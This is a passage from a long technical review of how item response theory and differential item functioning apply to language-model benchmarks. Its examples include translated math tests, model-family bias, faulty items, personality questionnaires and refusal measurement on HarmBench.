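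The difference matters to anyone who picks a short test in one language to use in another. On Global MMLU, Dhar and colleagues kept the half of the items that were most informative in one language under each formula, then used them to rank new models in another language. The median correlation with the full test was 0.88 for the one-parameter formula, 0.78 for the two-parameter and 0.73 for the three-parameter. Selecting items by their average accuracy worked as well as using the one-parameter formula, so fitting that formula added nothing here.

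Because discrimination was so unstable, the DIF test covers difficulty alone. On MGSM, the 63 items with the steadiest difficulty ranks served as anchors, and Dhar and colleagues tested the other 187 against their English versions, correcting for the number of tests. On average, 48.3% of the tested items had shifted significantly, with a range of 34% to 63% across the ten languages. On Global MMLU the average was 31.8%:

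| Language | Items with DIF relative to English | Average size of shift (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

Swahili accounts for much of the average, which would be about 24% without it. The sizes don't distinguish items that became easier relative to the anchors from items that became harder.

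Across both benchmarks, for a model with a 50% chance of answering an item correctly in English, the average shift in difficulty changes that chance by about 22 percentage points in the other language, to about 28% or 72%. For items with significant DIF, the average change is about 38 points, to about 12% or 88%. The effect is smaller for items that are easy for the model. If its chance in English is 95%, an upward shift in difficulty of 1.14, the average size on MGSM, would lower the chance only to about 86%.

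The 48.3% figure is too high for the whole benchmark. Dhar and colleagues set aside the steadiest quarter of the items as anchors, which left the less steady ones to be tested, and they chose those anchors from the same answers that they used for the test. If none of the anchors shifted, the share is about 90 of the 250 items, or 36%. The standard errors also don't account for how closely related many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are, so some of the significant shifts are probably noise.

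All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and some of the shifts may reflect their limited Swahili or Telugu, as the GPT OSS 20B result suggests. Dhar and colleagues also seem to have used the original MGSM translations, so known errors in those translations presumably account for some of the DIF. Comparing their list of shifted items with the corrections by Peter and colleagues would help show how much of it they explain.

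In an appendix, Dhar and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that matching on ability is "ill-defined here", because the language itself affects how well models perform overall. Anchor items avoid this problem only if they haven't shifted themselves, so the 48.3% is the share of items that shifted relative to the steadiest ones.

They conclude that science items are more stable across languages than other items, because the difficulty rankings agree better. Yet STEM has the highest DIF rate of the six Global MMLU domains, at 45.1%, and the humanities have the lowest, at 23.5%. Both findings can be true if STEM items differ more in difficulty, since widely spaced items can shift a long way without changing rank. But screening items by rank instead of DIF would then lead an evaluator to trust the STEM items most instead of least.

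Dhar and colleagues recommend retranslating or removing the shifted items but don't test either remedy. Removing them from MGSM would eliminate more than a third of the problems in a typical language.

### Near-tied models on five benchmarks

Biased items should matter most when two models have nearly the same score. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether such models keep their order when scored only on items that aren't biased for or against any model family. They had answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in WinoGrande, it identifies what an ambiguous word refers to. They sorted the models by name into five families: Qwen, Llama,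 Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

For each model and item, they fitted

logit P = η + b + δ

b is the item's easiness, η is what the model's abilities predict for the item, and δ is the extra advantage or disadvantage the model's family has on it. Zheng and Yang estimated η without using the family labels and allowed between 8 and 128 dimensions of ability, depending on the benchmark, so a second ability is less likely to be mistaken for bias. The five families' δ's add up to zero on each item, and the item's DIF is the difference between the largest and the smallest. If the δ's are 0.5, 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.6, the DIF is 1.1.

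Zheng and Yang then built a shorter test from the items with little DIF. Within each subject, they sorted the items into up to four bands of easiness and kept the half of each band with the lowest DIF. They weighted the remaining items so that every band counted as much as before.

Zheng and Yang divided the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. They selected items using one half's models, scored the other half's models on those items, and then swapped the halves. They did this so that chance quirks in a model's answers would not affect both the choice of items and the model's ranking on those items.

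Any test half as long will reorder some near-tied models by luck. To measure this, they drew 1,000 random subsets with the same number of items from each band and the same weights. They then counted how often pairs of models from different families, with full scores within one percentage point of each other, changed order:

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on a typical random subset | Excess (points) |
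|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

Overall rankings on the low-DIF items were close to those on the full test. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.900 and 0.948, and at most 4.2% of all model pairs from different families changed order. But on MMLU-Pro, nearly half of the near-tied pairs changed order. At 50%, the order on the full test would be no help in predicting the order on the low-DIF items. WinoGrande showed no more reversals than random halves of the test did, but it has only 1,267 items, and the random halves already reversed about a third of the near ties.

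Bias towards particular families explains only part of the excess. Near-tied models from the same family also changed places more often on low-DIF items than on random subsets, by a little over 10 points on each of the four benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, this is more than half the excess between families. Selecting items for low DIF must therefore change the test in another way too. Zheng and Yang checked whether the low-DIF items were worse at separating strong models from weak ones, but an excess of 14.2 to 24.0 points remained when they used random subsets that separated models about equally well.

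The size of the effect also depends on how the analyst estimates ability. When Zheng and Yang replaced their approximation with a direct fit of the multidimensional formula, the excess fell to between 7.5 and 23.1 points on the four benchmarks. On MMLU it dropped from 24.4 to 9.2 points. Near ties are fragile under both methods, but a figure such as 24 points for MMLU is not a measure of how biased that benchmark is.

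No model family scored higher on the low-DIF items than on the full test in every benchmark. Gemma models scored 2.0 points higher on MMLU's low-DIF items but 0.5 points lower on HellaSwag's. Llama models scored 1.5 points lower on HellaSwag's and 0.1 points higher on WinoGrande's. So the results don't support a claim that popular benchmarks consistently favor one developer's models.

However, the family effects are only partly noise. Zheng and Yang estimated them separately in the two halves of the model population, and the estimates correlated at between 0.31 and 0.59. An item that favours Qwen models from one set of uploaders tends to favour Qwen models from the other.

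### What reviewers find in the items

Whether to drop such an item depends on why it behaves that way. Reviewers have had most success with a simpler screen for items that seem broken for every model. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the one-parameter formula. If it holds, models that pass one item should be more likely to pass any other. An item whose results correlate weakly or negatively with the rest is therefore suspicious. For instance, the strongest models will tend to fail an item whose answer key is wrong.

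Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest rate of confirmed faults, 42 of the 50 items (84%) were faulty. The faults usually had a specific cause. In a question about the price of popsicles, the marking program accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". A Thai exam question had a wrong option because software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three. In AIR-Bench, the safety benchmark, one prompt asked in Australian slang for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". Models that misinterpreted "bird", which here means a woman, wrote about actual birds and got better safety scores because their stories avoided the stereotype.

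The 84% partly reflects how common faults are. In a separate check of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, the English arithmetic benchmark from which MGSM comes, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the marking program. A reviewer who picked GSM8K questions at random would also have found many faults. Still, Truong and colleagues show that their method finds known faults in GSM8K faster than two simpler methods do. They also acknowledge that a sound item can look suspicious if it requires a different ability from the rest of the test.

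*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, used an even simpler screen. Experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models answered correctly. They marked two for removal and 19 for revision. The builders left all 21 marked questions out of the scoring but intend to restore the 19 after revising them.

Reviewers have much more trouble explaining DIF between groups. Zheng and Yang took 250 items with high DIF in both halves of their data and paired each with a low-DIF item from the same subject and easiness band. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, labelled all 500 items for ten features, including quantitative reasoning, factual knowledge, wordplay and negation, without being told which had high DIF. None of the features reliably distinguished the high-DIF items. The largest difference was in content about space or time, which one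 model found 9.6 percentage points less often in the high-DIF items, but the other model found a difference of only 0.8 points. The categories were broad and no human expert checked the labels, so this method may have missed an explanation.

Research on school exams has had a similar problem for longer. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained a language model to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 English and mathematics questions, then measured which words contributed most to the predictions. The text explained 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups compared. For girls and boys with the same overall ability estimate, words such as "narrator", "summarize" and "feelings" predicted an advantage for girls, and words such as "growth", "decay" and "rounded" predicted one for boys. Some influential words, such as "two" and "for", seemed meaningless.

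Most of the meaningful words belong to topics the exams are supposed to cover. Maeda and Lu conclude that much of the DIF comes from these topics rather than from faulty questions, which may be why reviewers often can't agree on what is wrong with a question that shows DIF.

The school questions had also gone through careful checks for bias when they were written. Only about 1.2% of them differed between boys and girls by 1.5 units or more on the ETS scale. The average shift on MGSM, 1.14 in log-odds, equals about 2.7 units. The comparison is rough because sexes and languages are very different kinds of group, but it suggests that repairing biased items would improve translated benchmarks more than professional exams.

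### When removing items hides a weakness

The main objection to removing items is that if DIF reflects a real difference in ability, dropping the items removes the evidence of that difference.

This problem can be severe, as the benchmark of 900 history and 100 chemistry items shows. Suppose every model from one developer performs like model A, scoring 85% in both subjects, and every model from another performs like model B, scoring 95% in history and 35% in chemistry. In log-odds, the B models are 1.21 ahead in history and 2.35 behind in chemistry. Matching on total score roughly sets the average shift across items to zero, so the history items show a shift of 0.36 in favour of the B models and the chemistry items show a shift of 3.20 against them.

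On the ETS scale, these are about 0.8 and 7.5 units. The history items count as negligible and the chemistry items as large, because history makes up most of the test and so sets the baseline. An analyst who drops every item with large DIF will drop all of the chemistry. The B models then lead 95% to 85%, and the results don't show that they are bad at chemistry. Maeda and Lu suggest that something similar happens in schools. If girls write better than boys with the same total score, boys must be doing better on other questions, but only the writing questions show DIF because there are fewer of them.

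The near-tie results are evidence for this worry. In the three benchmarks with several subjects or tasks, Zheng and Yang used half of the models to pick out the subjects or tasks where each family did unusually well or badly. In 58 of 60 checks, the family deviated in the same direction in the other half. Differences in what the families are good at would produce such a consistent pattern by subject, but isolated mistakes in individual questions probably wouldn't. Zheng and Yang also say that their low-DIF items are not a better test and that their results don't justify removing the others.

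An analyst can prevent the worst outcome by keeping the balance of subjects fixed, but the same problem can arise within a subject. In the example, chemistry would keep its 10% of the weight, and the analyst would drop only the chemistry items with the most DIF. If the B models are bad at calculation, the chemistry items with the least DIF will tend to be those that need no calculation.

Zheng and Yang tested whether they could swap low-DIF items for others that draw on the same mix of abilities. When they strictly limited how far a substitute could differ from the original item, they found substitutes for less than 0.3% of the low-DIF items' weight on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. This may be partly because few items closely resemble any other when compared on up to 128 dimensions. The shortage of substitutes meant that their main comparison could not hold the mix of abilities constant.

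Another reply is to allow for more abilities before testing for DIF. When Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models on harmful requests, 13 of 398 requests showed DIF after matching on a single overall score, but only one did after matching within three narrower types of request. This reduces the risk of mistaking a specialized ability for bias, but allowing for too many abilities can hide real bias. If a marking program misreads the number format that many Llama models use, those models will fail the same items, and a flexible enough formula may attribute the failures to a missing ability.

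The most convincing reply is to change an item only when someone can say what is wrong with it. A wrong answer key is a fault whichever models' scores it lowers, and correcting it doesn't remove anything the test is meant to measure. Translation errors are the easiest faults to identify, because a bilingual reviewer can compare each translated item with the original. If the translation is accurate and a model still fails because it doesn't know a Swahili mathematical term, the failure reflects a real weakness in Swahili and the item should stay.

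Many items show DIF for no known reason. An evaluator can keep these items in the test and rank the models with and without them. If two models swap ranks, their order depends on the choice of items, and a lead of less than a point is a poor reason to prefer either one.

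## The case that psychometric methods do not carry over to language models

Overall scores, subgroup profiles and searches for biased items all use statistics designed for exams that people take. An examiner typically has thousands of mostly unrelated test-takers from a well-defined population, such as the students leaving school in one country. Evaluators of language models often have a few dozen models, many of them modified copies of one another, and it is unclear what population they represent. Sceptics think the methods can therefore produce precise numbers with no clear meaning.

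### Personality tests given to models

The clearest failures come from tests written for people. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave two questionnaires that measure five personality traits, including extraversion, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, such as "I am introverted" on the extraversion scale, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 6. A consistent respondent should then score about the same on both kinds of statement.

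Among 1,015,342 people who had answered the first questionnaire online, the average difference between the two scores was close to zero. The average difference was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, because the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. GPT-4's difference is larger than that of 89% of people, but fewer than one person in 200 has a difference as large as those of the other two models.

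For the second questionnaire, which has 60 statements, the researchers told each model to answer as 100 fictional people, each described in a few short sentences. In people's answers, the statements fall into five groups, one for each trait. No model's answers fitted this structure well enough, so invariance between people and models failed at the configural level, the lowest one. This made the usual comparison of loadings and intercepts pointless.

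The contrast with people is less stark than this suggests. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 or more is acceptable, a version with three sub-traits per trait scored 0.90 for people and at most 0.61 for the models. But a version without the sub-traits scored only 0.79 for people, against 0.78 for GPT-4. A sample of 100 questionnaires is also small for 60 statements, which tends to lower the index. The more useful warning is that an evaluator who checked only reliability would have seen nothing wrong. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a scale's items agree, was at least 0.90 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for people.

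The same group, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), later argued more generally in *Position* that a psychological test is calibrated on a particular population, and that its scores have no established meaning for a language model until someone validates it again. Human averages on one such questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66 across the five traits. A program that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on half the statements and 2 on the reverse-scored half, for an average of 3, so it appears to have an ordinary personality.

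Their worked example is the statement that the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance. The analysis had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4's answer to each was the same in every run.

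This example is weaker than it looks because the human loadings describe differences between people, while the 100 runs describe fluctuations in one model's answers. One person who took the test 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, and explain that treating each model as an individual would require a representative sample of models, which nobody knows how to define. Their results are a good reason not to interpret GPT-4's questionnaire scores as a human personality, but they are weaker evidence about whether models have stable traits of their own.

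Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, reached a similar conclusion with three models and two questionnaires. A review, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), describes two exceptions. One method inferred values from text models wrote freely, and largely recovered the structure theory predicts for human values. The other added detailed scenarios to the usual abstract statements, and the traits then correlated in sensible ways. The questionnaire format may therefore be part of the problem.

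Apparent successes need checking too. Researchers often compare two sets of loadings, x and y, with Tucker's φ:

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Suppose four items have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in a model. The order is reversed, yet φ is 2.20 / 2.30, or 0.96, because all the loadings are positive and of similar size. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of 37 models as stand-ins for Lithuanian survey respondents, compared φ with its values when the items were in random order. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of the 37 models did no better than random ordering, even where φ passed the conventional threshold of 0.85.

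These objections don't apply to fitting an IRT formula to models' own answers, which requires no human data. Sühr and colleagues want evaluators to use factor analysis and invariance tests to build new tests for AI. But calibrating a test on models doesn't guarantee that it measures anything of interest. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire written for language models. The answers had a coherent factor structure, but the scores were largely unrelated to how people rated the same models' behaviour.

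### Where people and chatbots diverge

Many evaluations report a human baseline, the score that people get on the same items. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues tested whether equal scores mean the same thing for people and chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken, and 40 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam with over 4,800 respondents. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times. The researchers matched people and chatbots on the number of other questions they got right, then looked for DIF.

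Logistic regression flagged 10 questions on each test. These are the average pass rates in chemistry for all the questions and for the eight flagged ones that two chemistry experts discussed:

| Chemistry questions | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 71% | 76% |
| Four that favoured chatbots (12, 16, 17, 19) | 46% | 89% |
| Four that favoured students (6, 7, 14, 15) | 87% | 49% |

The students' and chatbots' averages differ by 5 points, but an examiner could put either group about 40 points ahead by choosing different questions. Across all 22 questions, the correlation between the two groups' pass rates is about −0.07. With so few questions, the true correlation could be moderately positive or negative, but there is no sign that questions that are hard for students are also hard for chatbots.

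The experts thought that chatbots did well on questions that a fixed rule can answer, such as which substance loses electrons, and that they avoided wrong options designed to catch common student misconceptions. The experts thought chatbots did worse with diagrams of particles, subtle wording and long calculations. These explanations are plausible but untested, because the experts knew which group each question favoured and did not review any unflagged questions for comparison.

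The statistical results are also inconsistent. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 entrance exam questions. Logistic regression flagged 20 of the same questions but gave the opposite direction of DIF for every one. On chemistry question 17, chatbots had a pass rate of 98% and students 48%, yet the Mantel-Haenszel results list the question as a disadvantage for chatbots. Those results most likely have a reversed sign, because the raw pass rates fit the logistic regression.

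Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random students 50 times and repeating the analysis. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam. In chemistry it repeatedly flagged three questions whose results barely correlated with the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend excluding such questions. But the random students were separate people, while the 120 chatbot answer sheets came from six models. If everyone has a 70% chance of passing a question, the pass rate has a standard error of about 4 points for 120 independent test-takers, but 19 points for six test-takers whose answers never change between runs. Using six students and counting each one 20 times would have imitated the chatbot data more closely.

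Even so, gaps of 40 points on several questions are hard to dismiss, and they undermine the claim that a chatbot with an average student's score has an average student's knowledge of chemistry. Human difficulty ratings are also a poor substitute for model data. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a national exam in Brazil. A human baseline is still useful for deciding whether a chatbot could replace a person in a particular job, as long as the test items resemble the job.

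### Few models and many relatives

Tests that compare models only with other models avoid the difficulty with human baselines, but they still need enough models, and some benchmarks have very few. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists a response matrix for WebArena, a test of web navigation, with 14 rows for agents and 812 columns for items. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it plan and use tools, so its estimated ability depends partly on that software. If 14 equally able and independent agents pass an item half the time, the standard error of its difficulty is 1/√(14 × 0.25), or 0.53 in log-odds. The 95% interval extends about one unit either way, nearly as much as the average shift between languages on MGSM. With 1,000 agents, the standard error would be 0.06.

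The number of models tested on the same items can vary greatly. Takayama and Shimizu had about 6,480 open models for each MMLU subject but only 79 from HELM, another collection of results. They dropped 660 of the 14,042 items from their comparison because all the models in at least one collection got the same result on them. Such items may be very easy or very hard, but their exact difficulty can't be estimated from these results.

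In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied how small or unusual samples of models affect item response theory estimates. They simulated answers using item properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks, then checked how well four fitting methods recovered the known values under 18,000 conditions. Classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed, for example because models formed a weak cluster and a strong one.

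This matters for results already in use. Paquin and Jain fitted their MMLU formulas with variational inference, one of the four methods, which is faster because it approximates the range of plausible values instead of computing it exactly. They warn that this method understates the uncertainty. Stewart and colleagues used the same method to study harmful requests, with 81 models and 398 requests. A sample of 1,000 models is much safer in this respect than one of 81, if the models are independent.

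They usually aren't. The 1,000 models in the MMLU audit come from only 50 combinations of base family and size. Suppose each combination has 20 models, and let ρ be the correlation between two relatives' answers to an item after allowing for ability. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of independent models:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and m is the number in each group. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 models provide about as much information as 95 independent models, and the true standard errors are 3.2 times those calculated by assuming independence. A difference that seemed to be four standard errors from zero is then only 1.2 standard errors from zero. Nobody has reported ρ for MMLU. If it is 0.1, the 1,000 models provide about as much information as 345 independent models.

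Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for estimates of item difficulty, though not for statistics that count models. Their main evidence that the estimates are stable is a correlation of 0.992 between difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models. But each half contains relatives of the models in the other half, so both would reproduce the quirks of a popular base model. Keeping each model family within one half would be a harder test.

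Shared descent misleads most in comparisons between model families. In their appendix, Paquin and Jain use 319 Llama models as the reference group and place 42.9% of MMLU items in ETS class B or C for Mixtral models, 44.9% for Solar models and 30.2% for Yi models. If most of the Solar models descend from one base model, an item that base happened to do badly on will look biased against Solar. Adding more descendants of the same base would make the result more statistically significant, but would not show whether a newly trained Solar model would also do badly on the item.

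### Item difficulties in the next generation

Even a large and varied sample describes only the models that exist when researchers collect it. Sühr and colleagues list rapid progress among the open problems for AI measurement, because a population that changes every few months may be impossible to define. They ask whether researchers could develop methods that stay valid without a defined population. They add that benchmark answers can leak into training data, which makes the affected items easier for later models.

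Paquin and Jain provide a rare measurement of how far difficulties move. They estimated them once from 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and again from 606 newer ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets correlate at 0.832. Estimation error alone would limit the correlation to 0.967, so the correlation between the true difficulties is about 0.86. If the spread of difficulties stayed the same at 2.24 units, the typical change between generations is

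2.24 × √(2 × (1 − 0.86)) = 1.2 units

The same calculation for the random halves gives 0.3 units. Standard errors from a single pool of models therefore greatly understate how wrong the difficulty estimates could be for the next generation. But some of the change may come from the formula, because many early models were close to guessing on MMLU, and a formula without a guessing parameter can give inaccurate difficulty estimates for them.

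A change of this size can distort comparisons over time. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) fits item properties to models from all periods together, then keeps those properties fixed when it estimates abilities for each half-year. This puts every model on one scale, provided that the items work the same way throughout. If a quarter of the items became 1.2 units easier for new models because the questions leaked, a new model that is no better on the rest would appear to have gained about 0.3 units of ability, assuming all the items were equally hard before the leak.

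The correlation of 0.86 also shows that items that were hard for Pythia and Llama 2 were mostly hard for Llama 3. Students and chatbots showed no such agreement on the chemistry test. Old item properties are reasonable to use for a rough ranking of new models, but risky to use for deciding that a particular item is biased.

### Which problems the usual remedies solve

Regularisation, one remedy for small or irregular samples, pulls uncertain estimates towards a typical value. If item difficulties usually have a standard deviation of 1 around zero, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1 becomes 1.0, while an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.25 becomes 1.9. This prevents a handful of models from producing extreme estimates of item properties. It doesn't solve the problem of related models, which make the standard error too small and so the correction too weak. It also doesn't add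 information. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses the structure of eight safety benchmarks with 134 models and still can't determine whether the benchmarks measure two abilities or three.

Clustering accounts for shared descent by resampling whole families of models instead of single models, so that 20 related models no longer count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. This makes the sample much smaller. In a comparison of two developers, each side may consist of only a few lineages, which is too few to estimate how much a developer's lineages normally differ from one another.

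Simulated null distributions replace textbook cut-offs that assume large samples. Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of answers without differential item functioning to decide when a difference between the 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models was large enough to flag. This handles the small number of models well, since each simulation has just as few. But the simulations generate each model's answers independently once its ability is fixed, while related models actually share quirks. The cut-off is therefore right for unrelated models but probably too low for related ones, so it will produce too many false alarms unless the simulations include shared quirks.

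How demanding a test of held-out prediction is depends on what is held out. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the individual responses, and Paquin and Jain hid a twentieth. In both studies, the statistical model was fitted to other answers from the same language models and from their relatives. Such a test can show that one formula describes these language models better than another. To test whether item properties apply to a new family, an analyst has to hide a whole family. Testing whether they still apply to newer models requires fitting them on older models and predicting the newer ones' answers. Zheng and Yang's split by uploader was a step toward hiding whole families, though two uploaders can start from the same base model.

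The most robust reply is to make a narrower claim. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports how far each model's questionnaire score is from the human mean, in human standard deviations, but states that it doesn't assume the questionnaire measures the same trait in both. Similarly, an evaluator can report that the 11 Anthropic models refused a certain request more often than the 21 OpenAI models with similar overall scores. That statement remains true even if the models share an ancestor or new models are released, but it doesn't extend to the developers' future models.

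For a decision about one model, the narrower claim is often enough. Researchers can also run experiments on models that would be impossible with people. As Sühr and colleagues point out, researchers can give a model the same item afresh any number of times, change one feature of the item, or train several models on the same material before testing them. If a model fails a question in Swahili but answers it correctly after brief training on Swahili mathematical terms, that is better evidence about the cause of the failure than any comparison across a thousand related models.

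## Whether refusing harmful requests is one trait

A single safety score is easiest to defend if refusing harmful requests is one trait. A model that reliably refuses to help with fraud would also tend to refuse to help with hacking or harassment, so its overall refusal rate would be a fair guide to how it handles each kind of request. If refusal is several traits, two models with the same score can be unsafe in different ways. In recent studies, Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety is essentially one-dimensional on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, but Stewart and colleagues found that one ability could not explain how models respond to HarmBench.

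### One score for three kinds of request

Stewart and colleagues used published results from HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that tests models on five safety benchmarks and averages the results into one score. Four of the five could plausibly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of these, the 81 models pass 92% to 94% of items on average. The researchers call these three benchmarks saturated, meaning that almost every model passes almost every item, and analyse only the fourth, HarmBench, where the average pass rate is 67%.

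A saturated benchmark can still separate some models. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on one of the three, a set of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming work. Among those 67, a model at 95.7% fails 43 prompts and a model at 99.9% fails one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But a handful of failures per model is too few to show whether different models fail on different kinds of request.

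HarmBench has 398 usable items of three types. The 199 standard items make a harmful request directly, the 99 contextual items embed the request in a longer scenario, and the other 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and compared how well each one predicted the hidden responses. They measured this by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions and is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual outcome.

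| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter formula | 0.470 |
| One ability, one-parameter formula | 0.330 |
| One ability, three-parameter formula | 0.322 |
| Two to ten abilities, with no item types given | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three abilities, one for each type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one for each subject, such as cybercrime | 0.255 |

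A log-loss of 0.322 means that the actual response typically had a predicted probability of about 72%, and 0.258 raises that to about 77%. This improvement of 0.064 per hidden answer is large for this sort of comparison. It is about 180 times the 0.00035 that Paquin and Jain found when they added a second ability for MMLU.

In the first row of the table, the two-parameter formula predicts much worse than the one-parameter formula, even though it includes the one-parameter formula as a special case. Going by the fit statistics in the paper, it also fits the training responses worse, which shouldn't happen if the software has found the best fit. Stewart and colleagues sensibly use the three-parameter formula to represent the one-ability view. The one-parameter formula is simpler to fit and gives much the same answer, with log-loss falling from 0.330 with one ability to 0.263 with three. So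 the case against a single ability on the full set of items doesn't depend on the two-parameter formula's bad fit.

The seven subjects predict slightly better than the three types but need many more parameters. Stewart and colleagues prefer the three types for that reason and don't claim that three is the true number.

### How much of the split is copyright

The estimated abilities for standard and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, while the estimated ability for copyright requests correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it. A model that never memorized the text can't reproduce it, so it may pass the item without refusing anything.

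If so, the low correlations for copyright are weak evidence on whether refusal is one trait, because copyright items were never a good test of refusal. The researchers therefore removed these items and compared a one-ability model with a two-ability model, which has separate abilities for standard and contextual requests. Log-loss fell from 0.293 with one ability to 0.278 with two, and the two-ability model did better in all five random splits of the data. The gain of 0.015 is less than a quarter of the gain on the full benchmark, though the two comparisons use different one-ability formulas. The gain is also less certain, because the one-ability model here uses the two-parameter formula, which fitted very badly on the full benchmark. If it again fell short of its best fit, some of the gain is spurious.

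Even with a correlation of 0.785, the differences between the two abilities would be large enough to matter to someone choosing a model. If both abilities have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.785)), or 0.66. About a third of models would be at least 0.66 standard deviations better at one type of request than at the other. With the correlation of 0.965 that Paquin and Jain found between the two halves of MMLU, the same calculation gives 0.26. Stewart and colleagues say that their result supports some remaining structure among the non-copyright items but doesn't establish two distinct traits. That seems right, since scenarios are longer than direct requests, and a model could do worse on them because it loses track of the harmful part rather than because its willingness to help differs.

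### Developer differences that mostly disappear

The comparison between developers supports the same conclusion, though it is harder to interpret. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models within each type of request instead of on overall ability, the number of items with DIF fell from 13 to one, or from 17 to two with a second method, logistic regression.

Suppose one company's models pass 80% of every type of item, while another's pass 90% of the standard and contextual items and 50% of the copyright items. Both pass about 80% of HarmBench overall, so an analyst who matches on the overall score will compare them with each other, and the copyright items will show large DIF against the second company. If the analyst matches on the copyright score instead, they will compare the second company's models with models that also pass about half of the copyright items, and the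 DIF will disappear.

This has two possible explanations. One is that the single score was misleading because it combined separate abilities. Models that looked equally strict were not, and no individual request works differently for either developer. The other is that the developers do treat a whole class of requests differently, perhaps because one has a stricter policy on quoting song lyrics or on security research. In that case, the test no longer detects the effect of the policy because the narrower score, which is calculated from the same items the analyst is testing, already includes it.

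Stewart and colleagues leave both readings open because both predict the fall from 13 to one. More responses of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a policy that shifts every copyright item equally produces the same pattern as a different level of copyright ability. Similarly, a loss on every Swahili item could come from the language or from the models. Outside evidence might help separate the two readings. For instance, if a model recites old poems that are out of copyright but declines to recite recent ones that it demonstrably knows, poor memory isn't the explanation, and its developer has probably trained it to refuse.

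The fall from 13 to one also looks more complete than it is, because those counts use a strict cut-off, designed so that a whole set of tests would rarely produce even one false alarm. With an ordinary 5% cut-off for each item, the number of flagged items falls from 94 to 50. Chance alone would flag about 20 of 398, so much of the difference between the developers seems to remain after the narrower matching. Some of it may come from the small number of models and their shared ancestry. Cybercrime was the only subject in which more than one item still passed the strict cut-off, with two items by the main method and four by logistic regression.

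### Eight benchmarks and the price of strictness

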